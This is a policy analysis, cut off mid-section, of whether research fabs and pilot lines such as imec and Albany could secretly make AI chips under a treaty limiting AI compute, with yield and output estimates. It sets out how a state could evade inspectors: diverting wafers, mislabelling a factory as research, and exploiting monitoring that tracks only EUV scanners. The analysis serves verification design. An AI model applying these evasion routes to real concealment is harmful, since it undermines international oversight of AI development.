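# University cleanrooms, research institutes and pilot lines as cover for chip fabrication

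## Research fabs, production fabs and a ban on secret chipmaking

A fab is a factory or laboratory that makes computer chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. Commercial fabs make chips to sell. Research and teaching fabs include university cleanrooms, national laboratories and pilot lines, where engineers work out manufacturing processes before factories adopt them. Pilot lines are run by imec (Leuven, Belgium), NY CREATES (Albany, New York) and several institutes in China. The best-equipped research sites have the same kinds of machines that factories use to make processors for artificial intelligence (AI).

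That overlap would matter under an international agreement that limited or tracked AI chips. No such agreement exists, but researchers have drafted several, and most depend on knowing where new chips come from. A research site could in principle make AI chips its government does not report, or lend tools and staff to a factory its government keeps secret. Whether either is realistic depends first on what it takes to make an AI chip.

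### From wafer to AI chip

Suppliers slice wafers from an ingot of very pure silicon and polish them. Li (2023), in *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*, an introduction written for the Dutch machine maker ASML, describes the cycle that follows. One machine deposits a thin film of conducting, insulating or semiconducting material on the wafer. Another coats the film with photoresist, a layer that reacts to light. A lithography machine then shines light through a reticle, a plate carrying the pattern for one layer of the circuit, and its lenses or mirrors shrink the image onto the resist. A developer washes away part of the resist, and gases or chemical baths etch the resulting pattern into the film. At some layers, the fab also fires charged atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts and form transistors, the switches in a chip's circuits. The fab then repeats the cycle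 for the next layer.

A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, according to ASML's *How microchips are made*, and each has to line up with the others to within nanometres, or millionths of a millimetre. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Only ASML sells EUV machines. Older and more common deep ultraviolet machines print the coarser layers. A speck of dust can ruin a chip, so fabs make chips in cleanrooms. The strictest grade of cleanroom allows at most ten particles of 100 to 200 nanometres per cubic metre of air, and none larger.

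Each wafer carries many copies of the same rectangle of circuitry, each called a die. The usual production wafer is 300 mm across and, as Li notes, may hold thousands of small dies or only a few dozen large ones. AI processors are among the largest dies.

Some dies never work. The share that do is the yield, and it depends on the size of the die and on the defect density, the average number of fatal flaws per square centimetre. Engineers often estimate yield with Murphy's formula, in which A is the die's area and D the defect density:

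Y = ((1 − e^(−AD)) / AD)²

*Embodied Emissions of 2.5D and 3D Scaling in Chipletized GPUs* (2026), a study of the carbon cost of AI processors, applies this formula with a defect density of 0.1 per square centimetre. At that density, a die of one square centimetre has a yield of 91 per cent, and a die of eight square centimetres, about the size of the processor in Nvidia's H100 AI chip, has a yield of 47 per cent. If the defect density is five times higher, the large die's yield drops to 6 per cent. An immature process therefore produces few working large dies, and research sites spend much of their time on immature processes.

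Testing separates the working dies from the faulty ones. Some fabs measure the circuits electrically while they are still on the wafer. The forum essay *Semiconductor Fabs III* explains that engineers would otherwise learn of a fault weeks later, at the final test of the finished chip. A diamond saw then cuts the wafer into separate dies.

This is only part of making an AI chip. The processor needs data faster than ordinary memory can supply it, so manufacturers place the processor beside high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory dies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that the processor die and memory stacks usually sit on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring that makes the connections between them short and dense. Conventional packaging cannot make the connections dense enough. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that fabricates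 most advanced processors, also does most of this packaging. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply HBM to the leading American chip designers. By the end of 2025, memory accounted for about two-thirds of the component cost of these designers' AI chips.

A laboratory that managed to make a working processor die would still not have an AI chip of the usual kind. It would need memory stacks and a packaging line, and under an agreement it would have to get both without anyone reporting them. It would also have to keep the work secret for some time, since Epoch AI estimates that fabs make the processor dies about 16 weeks before the finished chips ship and that packaging takes place about eight weeks before shipping.

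### University cleanrooms, pilot lines and production fabs

Fabs differ in how fine a circuit they can make and in how many wafers they can process. The industry describes the first by node, a generation of chip process with a label such as 65 nm or 7 nm. The label once gave the size of real features on the chip. It no longer does, as *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out, but a smaller number still means a more advanced process.

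Fabs measure their capacity in wafer starts, the number of wafers that enter processing in a month or a year. At a research site, this number can overstate chip output because it may include short-loop wafers as well as full-flow ones. A full-flow wafer goes through every step and comes out with finished circuits. A short-loop wafer goes through only a few steps, to test an etching recipe or a new material, for example, and never becomes a chip. NY CREATES's *Infrastructure and Capabilities* gives separate figures for the two on the Albany line, and the short-loop figure is four times the full-flow figure.

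A university cleanroom is a shared teaching and research facility. The one at Stanford covers 10,000 square feet, and the university's *Stanford Nanofabrication Facility* lists medicine, biology, fundamental physics and astronomy among the fields it supports. People from companies and government laboratories can also use it after completing [safety and instrument training](#) with the staff.

NNCI's *nano@stanford*, a guide that a national network of such facilities publishes for new users, sets out the procedure step by step. University sites tend to use small wafers. The University of Oregon's *Knight Campus Cleanroom* gives a maximum diameter of 150 mm, which has a quarter of the area of a 300 mm production wafer. Many users come for a single process step, and some write their patterns directly with electron-beam lithography, which is precise but slow.

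A pilot line has a complete or nearly complete set of chipmaking tools, but its staff use them to develop and test processes, and its output is small. According to imec's *Infrastructure*, chipmakers use imec's line to try new technologies, equipment suppliers use it to prove their machines, and start-ups use it to build prototypes. A pilot line can have the tools for a node without having a settled process for it. NY CREATES describes its tools as fit for developing processes at 7 to 5 nm, but the established process on which it makes customers' designs is at 65 nm.

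A production fab runs a stable process in volume to make chips for sale. The forum essay *Semiconductor Fabs II* describes the operations staff's job as producing as many wafers as possible, as fast as possible, without spoiling the process. Engineers on a pilot line deliberately change the process to study it.

The European Union's Chips Act of 2023 defines production capability as a facility's ability to make certain types of product, and production capacity as its maximum potential output. A pilot line may have a good deal of capability but very little capacity.

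In practice, the categories overlap. Alongside its 300 mm research line, imec runs an older 200 mm cleanroom that it offers for both development and manufacturing. The Chips Act defines a pilot line by technology readiness, a nine-level scale from a basic principle to a system in regular use, and lets pilot lines reach level 8, which is close to production. Governments may also want a pilot line to become a production line. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which would replace the Act, aims to turn successful pilot lines into commercially viable manufacturing.

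### Why an agreement would track chip production

AI developers need data, algorithms, skilled people and computing power. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to police. Sastry and colleagues argue that computing power is easier for governments to regulate because large clusters of chips are detectable, chips can be counted and physically withheld, and very few companies make the advanced ones.

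Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) offer a full draft treaty built on that idea in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. Their treaty would ban AI training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. It would also require every cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s to be kept at a site that the state has declared to inspectors. Monitoring of new chips would run from fabrication through memory, testing and packaging to installation. Where monitoring proved impossible, production would stop. The parties could also cap yearly output, so that no state could stockpile chips and then break out of the treaty before the others could react.

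Another article of the draft treaty restricts research into better ways of making AI chips. The treaty could therefore cover an advanced pilot line both for the chips it might produce and for the research its engineers do.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres, partly because secret data centres may be hard to find and partly because several small ones could train a system together. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres down to about 10 megawatts, or some 10,000 H100-equivalents; smaller sites may escape detection. If every new chip enters monitoring at the factory, they argue, inspectors need to search for hidden chips only once, at the start of the agreement. With even one overlooked source of new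 chips, inspectors would have to keep searching. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a covert fab for frontier AI chips infeasible today, but their reasoning concerns the size and complexity of building one, so it may not apply to a pilot line that already exists.

The most obvious reason for a state to want unreported chips is that inspectors would watch the reported ones, so it would need others for forbidden training. Given the draft treaty's limits, it would not need an enormous number. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10^24 operations; by the same arithmetic, 1,600 would take about a week if they worked together with no loss of efficiency. A government might also want a reserve in case its rivals were cheating, or chips for military work that it wanted to hide from foreigners. But the risk of discovery grows with every step, since secret chips also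 need a building, electricity and people to run them.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists measures that an agreement could apply to fabs, including surveillance to detect new construction, controls on machines and materials, and inspections to check how many chips a fab makes and whether their designs are authorised. States would also use their own satellites, signals interception and similar monitoring, known as national technical means. The draft treaty also lets a party demand a challenge inspection at short notice to settle a suspicion about a particular place. Research sites complicate all of these measures because much of what inspectors would look for has an innocent explanation there.

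### What "cover" can mean

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Baker distinguishes three ways a government could produce chips secretly. It could under-report the output of known machines, run undeclared machines at a declared fab, or build an undeclared fab. Research sites call for a slightly different division, because a government may declare a site and its equipment accurately but misstate the site's purpose.

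Diversion at a declared research line means making unreported chips at a site that inspectors know as a research facility. Suppose an institute reports 500 wafers in a month, all as process experiments, but 40 of them carry finished AI processors. The institute has declared its building, machines and wafer count accurately and lied only about what was on the wafers. The physical limits on diversion are how many full-flow wafers the line can run, how many dies work, and where the memory and packaging come from.

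A production fab registered as research is a factory whose research label is false or outdated. For example, a national process development centre might open with a real research programme but six years later be running one product day and night, with its entry in the register unchanged. The government may have planned this from the beginning, or the centre may have drifted into production as its process matured. The small capacity of pilot lines offers little reassurance here, because the site no longer operates as one. The risk depends more on how often research institutes have turned into producers and on whether inspectors would notice.

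Research sites support a hidden fab when they supply tools, parts, processes or trained people to a secret factory elsewhere. In a hypothetical case, a university and a state institute train 60 technicians and develop an etching process over several years, and the technicians then go to work at a plant that the state has never declared. Because neither site makes AI chips, an inspector could count every wafer at both and find nothing wrong. Evidence of this kind of help would have to come from purchases, shipments and the careers of the people trained there.

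Research sites run few wafers, which limits how many chips they could make in secret. The Albany line's stated capacity is a little over 10,000 full-flow wafer starts a year, while Epoch AI estimates the world's supply of wafers at the most advanced nodes at 3.2 to 3.5 million for the chips of 2025. The worry is that research sites also have lawful reasons to own the most advanced tools and to employ people who know how to use them. *imec opens NanoIC pilot line to drive innovation in sub-2 nm SoC*, a trade report from February 2026, describes a new cleanroom due to receive ASML's most advanced type of EUV machine, where imec's researchers work beside staff from chipmakers, suppliers, start-ups and universities. The arrival of such a machine at an unregistered factory would be strong evidence of a violation, but at a research institute it is routine, and inspectors could learn little from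 the machine's presence about what it prints.

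## What the main pilot lines own and how many wafers they run

Pilot lines publish details of their machines more readily than their output, but NY CREATES, the non-profit that owns and runs the Albany site, gives figures for both kinds of wafer run on its 300 mm line. It says the line, which is staffed day and night, can start more than 10,000 full-flow wafers a year or more than 40,000 short-loop ones. Both kinds use the same machines, so the line could start 5,000 full-flow and 20,000 short-loop wafers in a year, for example, but not 50,000 wafers in all. The ratio implies that the average short-loop wafer takes about a quarter of the machine time of a full-flow one.

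Albany's ten thousand wafers a year is about 830 a month, or 27 a day. A large production fab starts tens of thousands a month. At 30,000 a month, it starts as many in ten days as Albany runs in a year.

The Albany figure is a maximum, and NY CREATES does not say how many wafers it actually starts or which process the figure assumes. The process matters because a wafer at 5 nm goes through many more steps than one at 65 nm and takes up more machine time, so the same line would finish fewer wafers a year at 5 nm.

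NY CREATES also gives no date for the wafer figure, which it lists beside 100,000 square feet of cleanroom (about 9,300 m²). In *Albany NanoTech’s Potential to Support the National Semiconductor Technology Center*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, counted 135,000 square feet of 300 mm cleanroom at the complex and expected a new building to raise the total to 185,000. Either the wafer count is older than the CSIS survey, or it leaves out space that companies on the site run for themselves. Either way, the whole complex could probably start more wafers than the published number. Operators now have reasons to quote a high figure because they compete for customers and public money, but a government might prefer a low figure under an agreement that limited chip production.

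The new building, NanoFab Reflection, houses a High-NA (high numerical aperture) EUV machine. Its optics collect light over a wider angle than those of a standard EUV machine, so it can print finer lines in a single exposure. CSIS puts the price at about $400 million and notes that NY CREATES, not a chip company, will own the machine. The centre already offered its users standard EUV lithography while builders were finishing the new cleanroom, according to NY CREATES's *Governor Hochul Celebrates Official Opening of Major New R&D Center*.

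The first large parts of the High-NA machine reached Albany in July 2026, and by 30 November engineers had run their first wafers through it. *NY Creates unveils latest in chips manufacturing efforts* (Shrestha, 2026) reported that day that the centre was open for business. Partners could not yet use the machine because, according to the local news report *Albany chip research center opens after its first wafer runs* (2026), it still had to complete qualification, the tests that show whether a machine performs accurately and repeatably enough for others to rely on it.

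### Why the tools for a node are not a process

The gap between Albany's 7 to 5 nm tools and the 65 nm process on which it makes its customers' designs is not suspicious, because a process requires more than tools. It is an ordered list of steps, many hundreds of them at an advanced node, with the machine settings for each, and the steps depend on one another. If engineers deposit a film slightly too thick, the etch that follows has to run longer, which may damage the layer beneath. Heat at a late step can move atoms that an early step put in place. Engineers therefore have to tune the whole sequence by repeatedly running wafers, measuring them and making changes. This is slow because a full-flow wafer takes weeks or months to finish.

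Intel's experience suggests how long it takes to bring a High-NA machine into production. Cutress (2026), in *Intel Starts Shipping High-NA EUV Silicon*, recalls visiting the company's D1X fab in Oregon in April 2024, when workers had just finished installing ASML's first such machine and test wafers were still some months away. Intel and ASML announced its use in high-volume manufacturing 27 months later, in July 2026, and even then it printed only some of the layers of one family of laptop processors. Intel had an easier task than a research institute would have, because the rest of its process already worked and its standard EUV machines could print the same layers in several steps.

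Chip designers work from a process design kit, a set of files that describes the transistors and wiring a process offers and the rules a design has to obey. imec issues a kit for a 2 nm process and, according to its 2025 overview, added blocks of on-chip memory to it in October of that year. Designers use this kit for "pathfinding", which means trying out circuits and systems before a manufacturing process exists for them. Although imec is the best-equipped research institute in Europe, it planned to use transistors made elsewhere for some of its hardware prototypes. It proposed in 2024 to start these from logic wafers made by a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs.

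A pilot line can narrow this gap, and imec intends to do so. Most research lines keep a baseline, a complete sequence of steps that staff hold steady so they can compare experiments against it. The baseline is the part of a pilot line that most resembles production. imec wants the baselines of its NanoIC project to be more repeatable and less prone to defects, and places them at technology readiness levels 3 (experimental proof that something works) to 6 (demonstration in realistic conditions). imec calls this much higher than is typical for research, but it is below the Chips Act's ceiling of level 8.

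### imec and its expansion

imec has published a wafer number for a small part of its business. In a leaflet for prospective customers, imec (2018) offered to develop a chip and then make it on its 200 mm line, in quantities of up to 1,000 wafers a year. A reader could easily take this for the capacity of the fab. It is in fact a limit on a service, and imec worded it as a limit on one customer's product, so several customers could each have had such a run. A customer who needed more could have the process moved to a partner foundry in Asia or to another fab. The line's standard processes were at 130 and 90 nm, several generations too old for a modern AI processor, and a 200 mm wafer has less than half the area of a 300 mm one.

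According to eeNews Europe's *imec adds image sensors to commercial development service*, imec worked only through research programmes shared among many companies until 2008. It then opened its first line, which runs 200 mm wafers, to contracts with single customers while bringing up a second, 300 mm line for more advanced research. The older research line became a small factory once imec had a more advanced one. imec did this openly and for specialised chips such as image sensors, but another institute could do the same with newer machines.

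Imec describes the floor space and tools of its 300 mm line but doesn't say how many wafers it runs. In February 2026, imec (2026) opened a 2,000 m² extension in Leuven, the first part of NanoIC to be built there, and put its total cleanroom space at over 12,000 m². It also said it would soon start building another 4,000 m² cleanroom, but gave no opening date. The total doesn't fit imec's own description of the site before the extension, which lists 8,000 m² for 300 mm wafers and 5,200 m² for 200 mm wafers, or 13,200 m² together, so the institute may count its floor space in more than one way. Together, the two additions would equal three-quarters of the 300 mm space that imec had before.

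Sources also differ on the number of new tools. In its overview of 2025, imec expected NanoIC to bring almost 100 tools to its own pilot line. The February 2026 announcement gives a figure of more than 100 over five years, but spreads them across imec and partner institutes in France, Germany, Finland, Romania and Ireland. The project costs €2.5 billion, according to the European Commission's *EU invests €700 million in newly opened NanoIC* (2026). The EU pays €700 million, national and regional governments pay another €700 million, and ASML and other companies pay the rest. These figures can't be converted into wafer numbers, because 100 tools chosen to work as one production line could process far more wafers than 100 chosen to let researchers try many different things.

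imec's High-NA machine is on site. It arrived in March 2026, and imec expected to have it fully qualified by the fourth quarter of the year, according to the announcement republished by Silicon Saxony (2026), a German industry association. Such machines are still very rare. TrendForce (2026), citing Reuters, put the number in the world at fewer than a dozen that month. By September ten were running at four customers and three more were on their way or under installation, as Huang (2026), in *High NA EUV chips near production, but economics will be the pacemaker*, reports.

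Wafer counts like Albany's are hard to find for other Western and Japanese lines. The French institute CEA-Leti opened its FAMES pilot line in January 2026 (Trueman, 2026, *EU launches NanoIC pilot line to oversee development of sub-2nm chips*). FAMES develops chips whose transistors sit on a thin film of silicon above an insulating layer, a design that suits low-power devices better than large AI processors. Inspectors could not work out the output of such lines from brochures and press releases, so they would have to ask each operator for its number of full-flow starts, by process and by month.

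### How a research line runs

A factory buys enough machines of each kind that no single step holds up the rest. A research line often has only one of each, because its staff need to be able to carry out every step but seldom need to do so quickly. When a machine breaks down, or an engineer takes it for a week of experiments, every wafer that needs it has to wait. The slowest or busiest machine limits the output of the whole line.

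That machine is not necessarily the lithography scanner. ASML rates the High-NA model it has supplied to Albany at 135 wafers an hour and says its High-NA machines are available 84 per cent of the time, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *ASML：High NA EUV累计曝光超135万片晶圆，10台客户系统投运* (2026). At those rates, one machine could print a layer on 10,000 wafers in less than four days. Printing 20 layers on each wafer would take about ten weeks.

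This estimate is only arithmetic on a manufacturer's rating, and a machine in experimental use will be slower. Still, it suggests that the scanner, the rarest tool on a pilot line, may have a lot of spare capacity. The operator could then increase output considerably by buying more of the ordinary machines for deposition, etching and cleaning, and counting only scanners under an agreement would not reveal the increase.

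Research lines spend much of their time on work that a factory would not allow. Engineers split a batch of wafers and treat each part differently to see which does better. They also try materials that a production manager would ban, because traces left in a machine can ruin the transistors on the next customer's wafers. In a 2018 leaflet, imec offers to bring "exotic materials" into its chip line on request. Afterwards, staff may have to clean the machine and test it again before they can trust it with other work. This work takes up machine hours without producing chips, which is one reason actual output may fall well below stated capacity.

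Other organizations often own the machines and employ the people in a pilot line's building. At Albany, IBM leases more than 70,000 square feet of offices and laboratories. Tokyo Electron, a Japanese toolmaker, has 80 of its own tools in 16,000 square feet of cleanroom, and CSIS says these can take wafers through a full flow. It is unclear whether NY CREATES counts the wafers run on those tools in its 10,000. NY CREATES had just over 850 staff of its own at the start of 2026, while about 3,000 people from companies, government and universities worked at the complex, according to its *Q1 Update 2026 Annual Review* (2026). Companies also lend engineers to joint projects, where they work beside professors and students.

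Tenants make secret production harder to hide in some ways and easier in others. Thousands of people from rival companies and several countries walk through the complex, and many of them could recognise a production run. But the same companies expect the operator to keep their work confidential, and NY CREATES lists the management of intellectual property among its services. An engineer who asks what is on a competitor's wafers will not find it odd to be refused an answer. A state institute with no foreign tenants would have the same confidentiality, but no outsiders on site who might recognise a production run.

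Pilot lines also exchange partly finished wafers with other sites. imec's 200 mm line adds layers to wafers from other foundries and can bond finished chips onto a wafer. The NanoIC partners have tools in six countries, and a new imec site in Málaga is to combine research with low-volume manufacturing and work closely with the 300 mm fab in Leuven. Wafer starts are a poor measure of this work, because an institute that adds the last layers to a foundry's wafer has not started a wafer, even though it may ship a finished chip. Institutes also start wafers that other sites complete.

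Some research campuses are also acquiring factories. The US Commerce Department and IBM plan to put up to $1 billion each into a new company that would run a secure 300 mm fab for quantum chips at Albany, according to Senator Schumer's office (*Schumer Celebrates Arrival of Cutting-edge Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography (EUV) Chip-making Technology Components*). Quantum chips are not AI processors, and the plan is public. But once the fab opens, the Albany complex will no longer be only a research site, and a register with one entry for the whole complex would be wrong.

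### Lawful reasons to own the newest tools

Research institutes need advanced machines before factories do. In the 2024 article, imec expected the industry to use nanosheet transistors for three generations, beginning with 2 nm, and then switch to a stacked design around 2031. Researchers have to find out years earlier whether the stacked design can be made, and with which machines. IBM, whose chip researchers work at Albany, showed a 2 nm test chip in 2021, while imec expected the first factories to reach that node in 2025. It would therefore be normal for an inspector to find a pilot line working several years ahead of the factories.

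That work can require the finest printing in the world without producing a chip that can compute. In 2025 imec presented electrical tests on metal lines that repeated every 20 nanometres, which its researchers had printed with a single High-NA exposure. The tests showed that the machine could pattern wires that small. Experiments of this kind need a scanner and the tools around it.

Toolmakers also use pilot lines. A company that sells etching or cleaning machines needs to know how they behave on wafers that other companies' machines have already processed, but it rarely owns a full line. CSIS reports that ASML, Tokyo Electron and Applied Materials can use Albany's line to test their machines and gather performance data. Applied Materials agreed to spend $600 million over seven years at a centre there in return for the use of cleanrooms and equipment, and New York State committed $250 million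 for tools. A second Japanese toolmaker, SCREEN, has since moved in and plans to invest more than $75 million in its first three years.

At a laboratory in Veldhoven, in the Netherlands, ASML and imec gave chipmakers and suppliers of materials and equipment access to a prototype High-NA machine, so that they could prepare for it before it reached their factories (ASML, 2024). Some machines at research sites are prototypes, and others belong to the companies testing them, so a site's inventory could change every few months for innocent reasons.

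Companies also share research lines because, as CSIS points out, most cannot afford one on Albany's scale. Start-ups and university groups use the shared lines for prototypes that a commercial foundry might reject because they need unusual steps or only a few wafers. Governments pay much of the cost of these lines, hoping to attract factories. Senator Schumer's office credits Albany with helping to persuade the memory maker Micron to build in New York State.

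Pilot lines also train people. imec runs courses on its 2 nm design kit and a two-day introduction to chipmaking. NY CREATES prepares its employees for apprenticeships as cleanroom operators and brings in college students for workshops. The most advanced training happens on the job. Rapidus, a start-up backed by the Japanese government, wants to make 2 nm chips in Japan, which had fallen behind in advanced manufacturing. CSIS reports that Rapidus was assigning 100 engineers to Albany to work with IBM on the nanosheet transistors its factory would need, and that imec also planned to send a team.

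Rapidus and its partners announced all of this, and the factory is not secret, but a government could use the same kind of posting to train staff for one that is.

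## How many AI chips a pilot line could make in a year

Albany's published ceiling of 10,000 full-flow wafers a year is a convenient basis for estimating a pilot line's output. The calculation below assumes that the operator stops all research and prints the same AI processor design on every wafer for a year. No pilot line is known to work this way, so the results illustrate scale and are not a forecast. They depend much more on the number of defects per wafer than on the number of wafers the line runs.

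### From wafers to working dies

Rectangular dies never quite fill a round wafer. Engineers estimate how many fit with a formula in which d is the diameter of the wafer and A the area of the die:

N = π(d/2)²/A − πd/√(2A)

The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's, and the second subtracts the dies that the edge would cut off. The processor in an H100 measures 814 mm², close to the largest die a fab can make, and about 63 fit on a 300 mm wafer. The formula slightly overestimates the count because it leaves out the gaps between dies and the unusable rim of the wafer. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, allowed for both and counted 120 dies of 456 mm² per wafer, compared with 124 from the formula.

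The simplest yield formula assumes that flaws land on the wafer at random and that any flaw kills the die it hits. With D again the defect density:

Y = e^(−AD)

At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 44 per cent of H100-sized dies work. That is about 28 per wafer, or about 280,000 a year for a line that processes 10,000 wafers a year. At 0.5 defects per square centimetre, fewer than 2 per cent work, which is about one per wafer, or about 11,000 a year.

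Murphy's formula, used earlier, predicts a higher yield for large dies because it allows for flaws that cluster and leave other parts of the wafer clean. The difference is small at a flaw density of 0.1, but at 0.5 the formula gives about 37,000 dies a year instead of 11,000. The choice of formula alone therefore makes the poor case uncertain by a factor of about three, and uncertainty about the process adds to that.

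Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has moved to smaller dies. Its main AI chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, has two processor dies of about 400 mm² each, according to Epoch AI's comparison of Huawei with Nvidia. The dies in its predecessor, the 910C, were about 665 mm² each. A wafer holds about 143 of the smaller dies. An Ascend 950 has roughly half the computing power of an H100, so about four working dies match one H100 in computing power.

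The table applies the simple formula to both designs for 10,000 wafers, before packaging losses. The density of 0.26 comes from an assumption about Huawei's phone chips, explained below.

| Flaws per cm² | Yield of 814 mm² die | H100-type chips a year | Yield of 400 mm² die | Two-die chips a year | Same, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44% | 280,000 | 67% | 480,000 | 240,000 |
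| 0.26 | 12% | 76,000 | 35% | 250,000 | 125,000 |
| 0.5 | 1.7% | 11,000 | 14% | 97,000 | 48,000 |
| 1.0 | 0.03% | 180 | 1.8% | 13,000 | 6,500 |

On a clean process, the H100 design gives slightly more computing power per wafer. At 0.5 flaws, the two-die design gives more than four times as much as the H100 design, and at 1.0 it still produces thousands of chips while the H100 design produces almost none. An estimate that assumes an H100-sized die on a poor process therefore understates the risk from pilot lines, because an operator with a poor process would choose a smaller die. Epoch AI thinks Huawei did so for this reason.

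A chip's computing power also depends on the process node. The two designs use almost the same area of silicon per chip, but the Huawei chip has half the computing power, partly because its maker cannot pack transistors as densely. According to Epoch AI, the best production process at SMIC, China's leading foundry, fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips. At 65 nm, the node of Albany's established process, a die of the same size would hold only a small fraction as many transistors as either. The table therefore applies only to a line with a working process at about 7 nm or better.

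### Dies that are only partly faulty

The simple formula counts a die with one flaw as scrap, but manufacturers often sell such dies. Much of an AI processor consists of identical cores, and the maker can switch off the faulty ones. CSET found that the first Ascend 910, which TSMC made, had 30 to 32 active cores, while the 910B, which SMIC made, had 20 to 25.

CSET's measurements of the older die show how much switching off bad cores can help. The die's 32 cores take up 182 of its 456 mm². At 0.5 flaws per square centimetre, about 10 per cent of dies would be perfect. About 25 per cent would have no flaw outside the cores, and almost all of those would have at least 25 working cores, so switching off the bad ones would give the maker two and a half times as many saleable dies. At 0.1 flaws per square centimetre, the saleable share would rise only from 63 to 76 per cent.

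The practice increases output most when the process is bad, and more for large dies than for small ones. If cores took up the same share of an H100-sized die, the 11,000 chips in the third row would become about 55,000, most of them only slightly weaker than intended. The smallest figures for the large die are therefore too low for a government that would accept imperfect chips.

### Why yield is hard to raise on a research line

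Doubling the number of wafers doubles output, but cutting the defect density from 0.5 to 0.1 defects per square centimeter raises the output of working H100-sized dies about 26-fold. Whether a pilot line could be a serious source of chips therefore depends mainly on how far it can reduce defects.

Keeping defects low is difficult because so many steps can go wrong. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*, an explainer from an American policy institute, lists contamination, equipment faults and conditions in the fab among the causes of defects, across hundreds of sequential steps. If a process has 500 steps and each leaves 99.9 per cent of dies unharmed, about 61 per cent of dies survive all of them. If each step leaves 99.5 per cent unharmed, only about 8 per cent survive.

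Engineers track down these small losses by repeatedly running batches of wafers through the same steps. The wafers should come out identical, so a difference between two batches points to a particular machine, chamber or delivery of chemicals. If the engineers have also changed the recipe, they cannot easily tell whether the change or a dirty chamber caused the extra flaws.

Factories get far more of this practice. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, reports that SMIC has run tens of thousands of wafers of the main Ascend processor die. A pilot line would need several years to match that if it did nothing else, and much longer in normal use. Fabs usually move wafers in batches of 25, so a line that processes 10,000 wafers a year runs 400 batches. If 20 research programmes share them equally, each gets 20 batches a year, many of them deliberately altered by its engineers.

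A pilot line does not always have to develop its process from scratch. A government that controls both a production fab and a research institute could transfer the fab's settled process and some of its engineers to the institute, if the machines were similar enough. The institute would then start with a much better yield than its own history suggests. Improving yield is also a legitimate subject of research, so a long series of identical wafers does not prove that the institute is in production. And a state whose military programme is short of chips might accept a yield of one working die per wafer, which would bankrupt a company.

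### What outsiders know about Huawei's yields

Huawei's chips are the best available comparison for a state that makes AI processors without the newest machines. The estimates vary, and all are indirect.

CSET could not tell why the 910B had fewer active cores than the original 910. SMIC may have made dies with 32 cores of which only 20 to 25 worked, or Huawei may have designed a smaller die to get more chips from scarce wafers. CSET also noticed that Huawei's documents first listed 50 cores for the 910C and later only 24, possibly because of manufacturing problems.

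Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, call SMIC's yields at 7 nm poor and blame an immature process, export controls and the size of the Ascend die. They still expected SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below to reach 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, and thought that a single-digit percentage of its capacity could produce more than a million Ascend dies. If they meant a million a year from 5 to 9 per cent of that capacity, at least 20 to 35 per cent of the 665 mm² dies would have to work. Their numbers need some care, because they also write that 20,000 wafers a month could produce millions of Ascend dies each month. That many wafers would yield only about 1.6 million dies of that size even if every one worked.

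Epoch AI assumes a 70 per cent yield for Huawei's Kirin 9020 phone chip, which has a 137 mm² die, and calculates that an 800 mm² die would then have a yield of 12 per cent. This implies about 0.26 flaws per square centimetre, the figure in the table's second row. At that density, a 665 mm² die would have a yield of about 18 per cent, just below the range implied by Patel and colleagues. This agreement offers limited reassurance because the 70 per cent is an example chosen to explain the effect of die size, not a measurement.

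Huawei's shipments don't show how many dies SMIC gets from each wafer. Huawei sold about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, but according to Patel and colleagues, it had obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC in violation of export controls and used many of them in that year's chips. Dividing Huawei's sales by the number of wafers SMIC processed would therefore count some of TSMC's dies as SMIC's.

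Even so, if these estimates are right and China's leading foundry still has around 0.2 flaws per square centimetre after tens of thousands of wafers, a research institute with similar machines and far less practice would probably do worse. The lower three rows of the table would therefore be more realistic than the first, at least for an institute that has not copied a mature process. A Western pilot line with EUV machines and engineers from leading chipmakers could do better, although it too would lack practice.

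### How many wafers one scanner could serve

The lithography machine would not limit such a line's output. At the rated speed used earlier, one High-NA scanner could print the assumed 20 EUV layers on about 4,100 wafers a month, or 50,000 a year. With twice as many layers, or at half the rated speed, it could still handle 25,000 wafers a year, well above Albany's ceiling.

High-NA machines expose only half as much area at a time as standard EUV machines. An operator could print a 400 mm² die with one in a single exposure, but for an 814 mm² die would have to join two exposures or use a standard machine.

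EUV isn't strictly necessary either. SMIC makes Ascend processors with deep ultraviolet machines, which need several exposures to print what EUV can print in one. Patel and colleagues consider ASML's NXT:1980, a deep ultraviolet model that Chinese fabs could still buy, fully capable of making 7 nm chips if the buyer can accept slower production and lower yield. A research institute with no EUV machines could therefore produce the kinds of chips in the table's right-hand columns, and monitoring only EUV machines under an agreement would not detect it.

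The ordinary machines are more likely than the scanner to set the limit. Suppose a research line has one etching machine of a particular type, which handles 20 wafers an hour and runs 70 per cent of the time, and each wafer has to pass through it 15 times. The line can then finish at most about 8,000 wafers a year, however fast the scanner is. These are round numbers for illustration, but the result is close to Albany's ceiling. A second etching machine would double it, unless another machine limited output first.

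### Memory and packaging

High-bandwidth memory is a tighter limit than any machine on the line. An H100 has five working stacks of it, so 280,000 such chips would need 1.4 million stacks. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to produce only about 2 million stacks in 2026.

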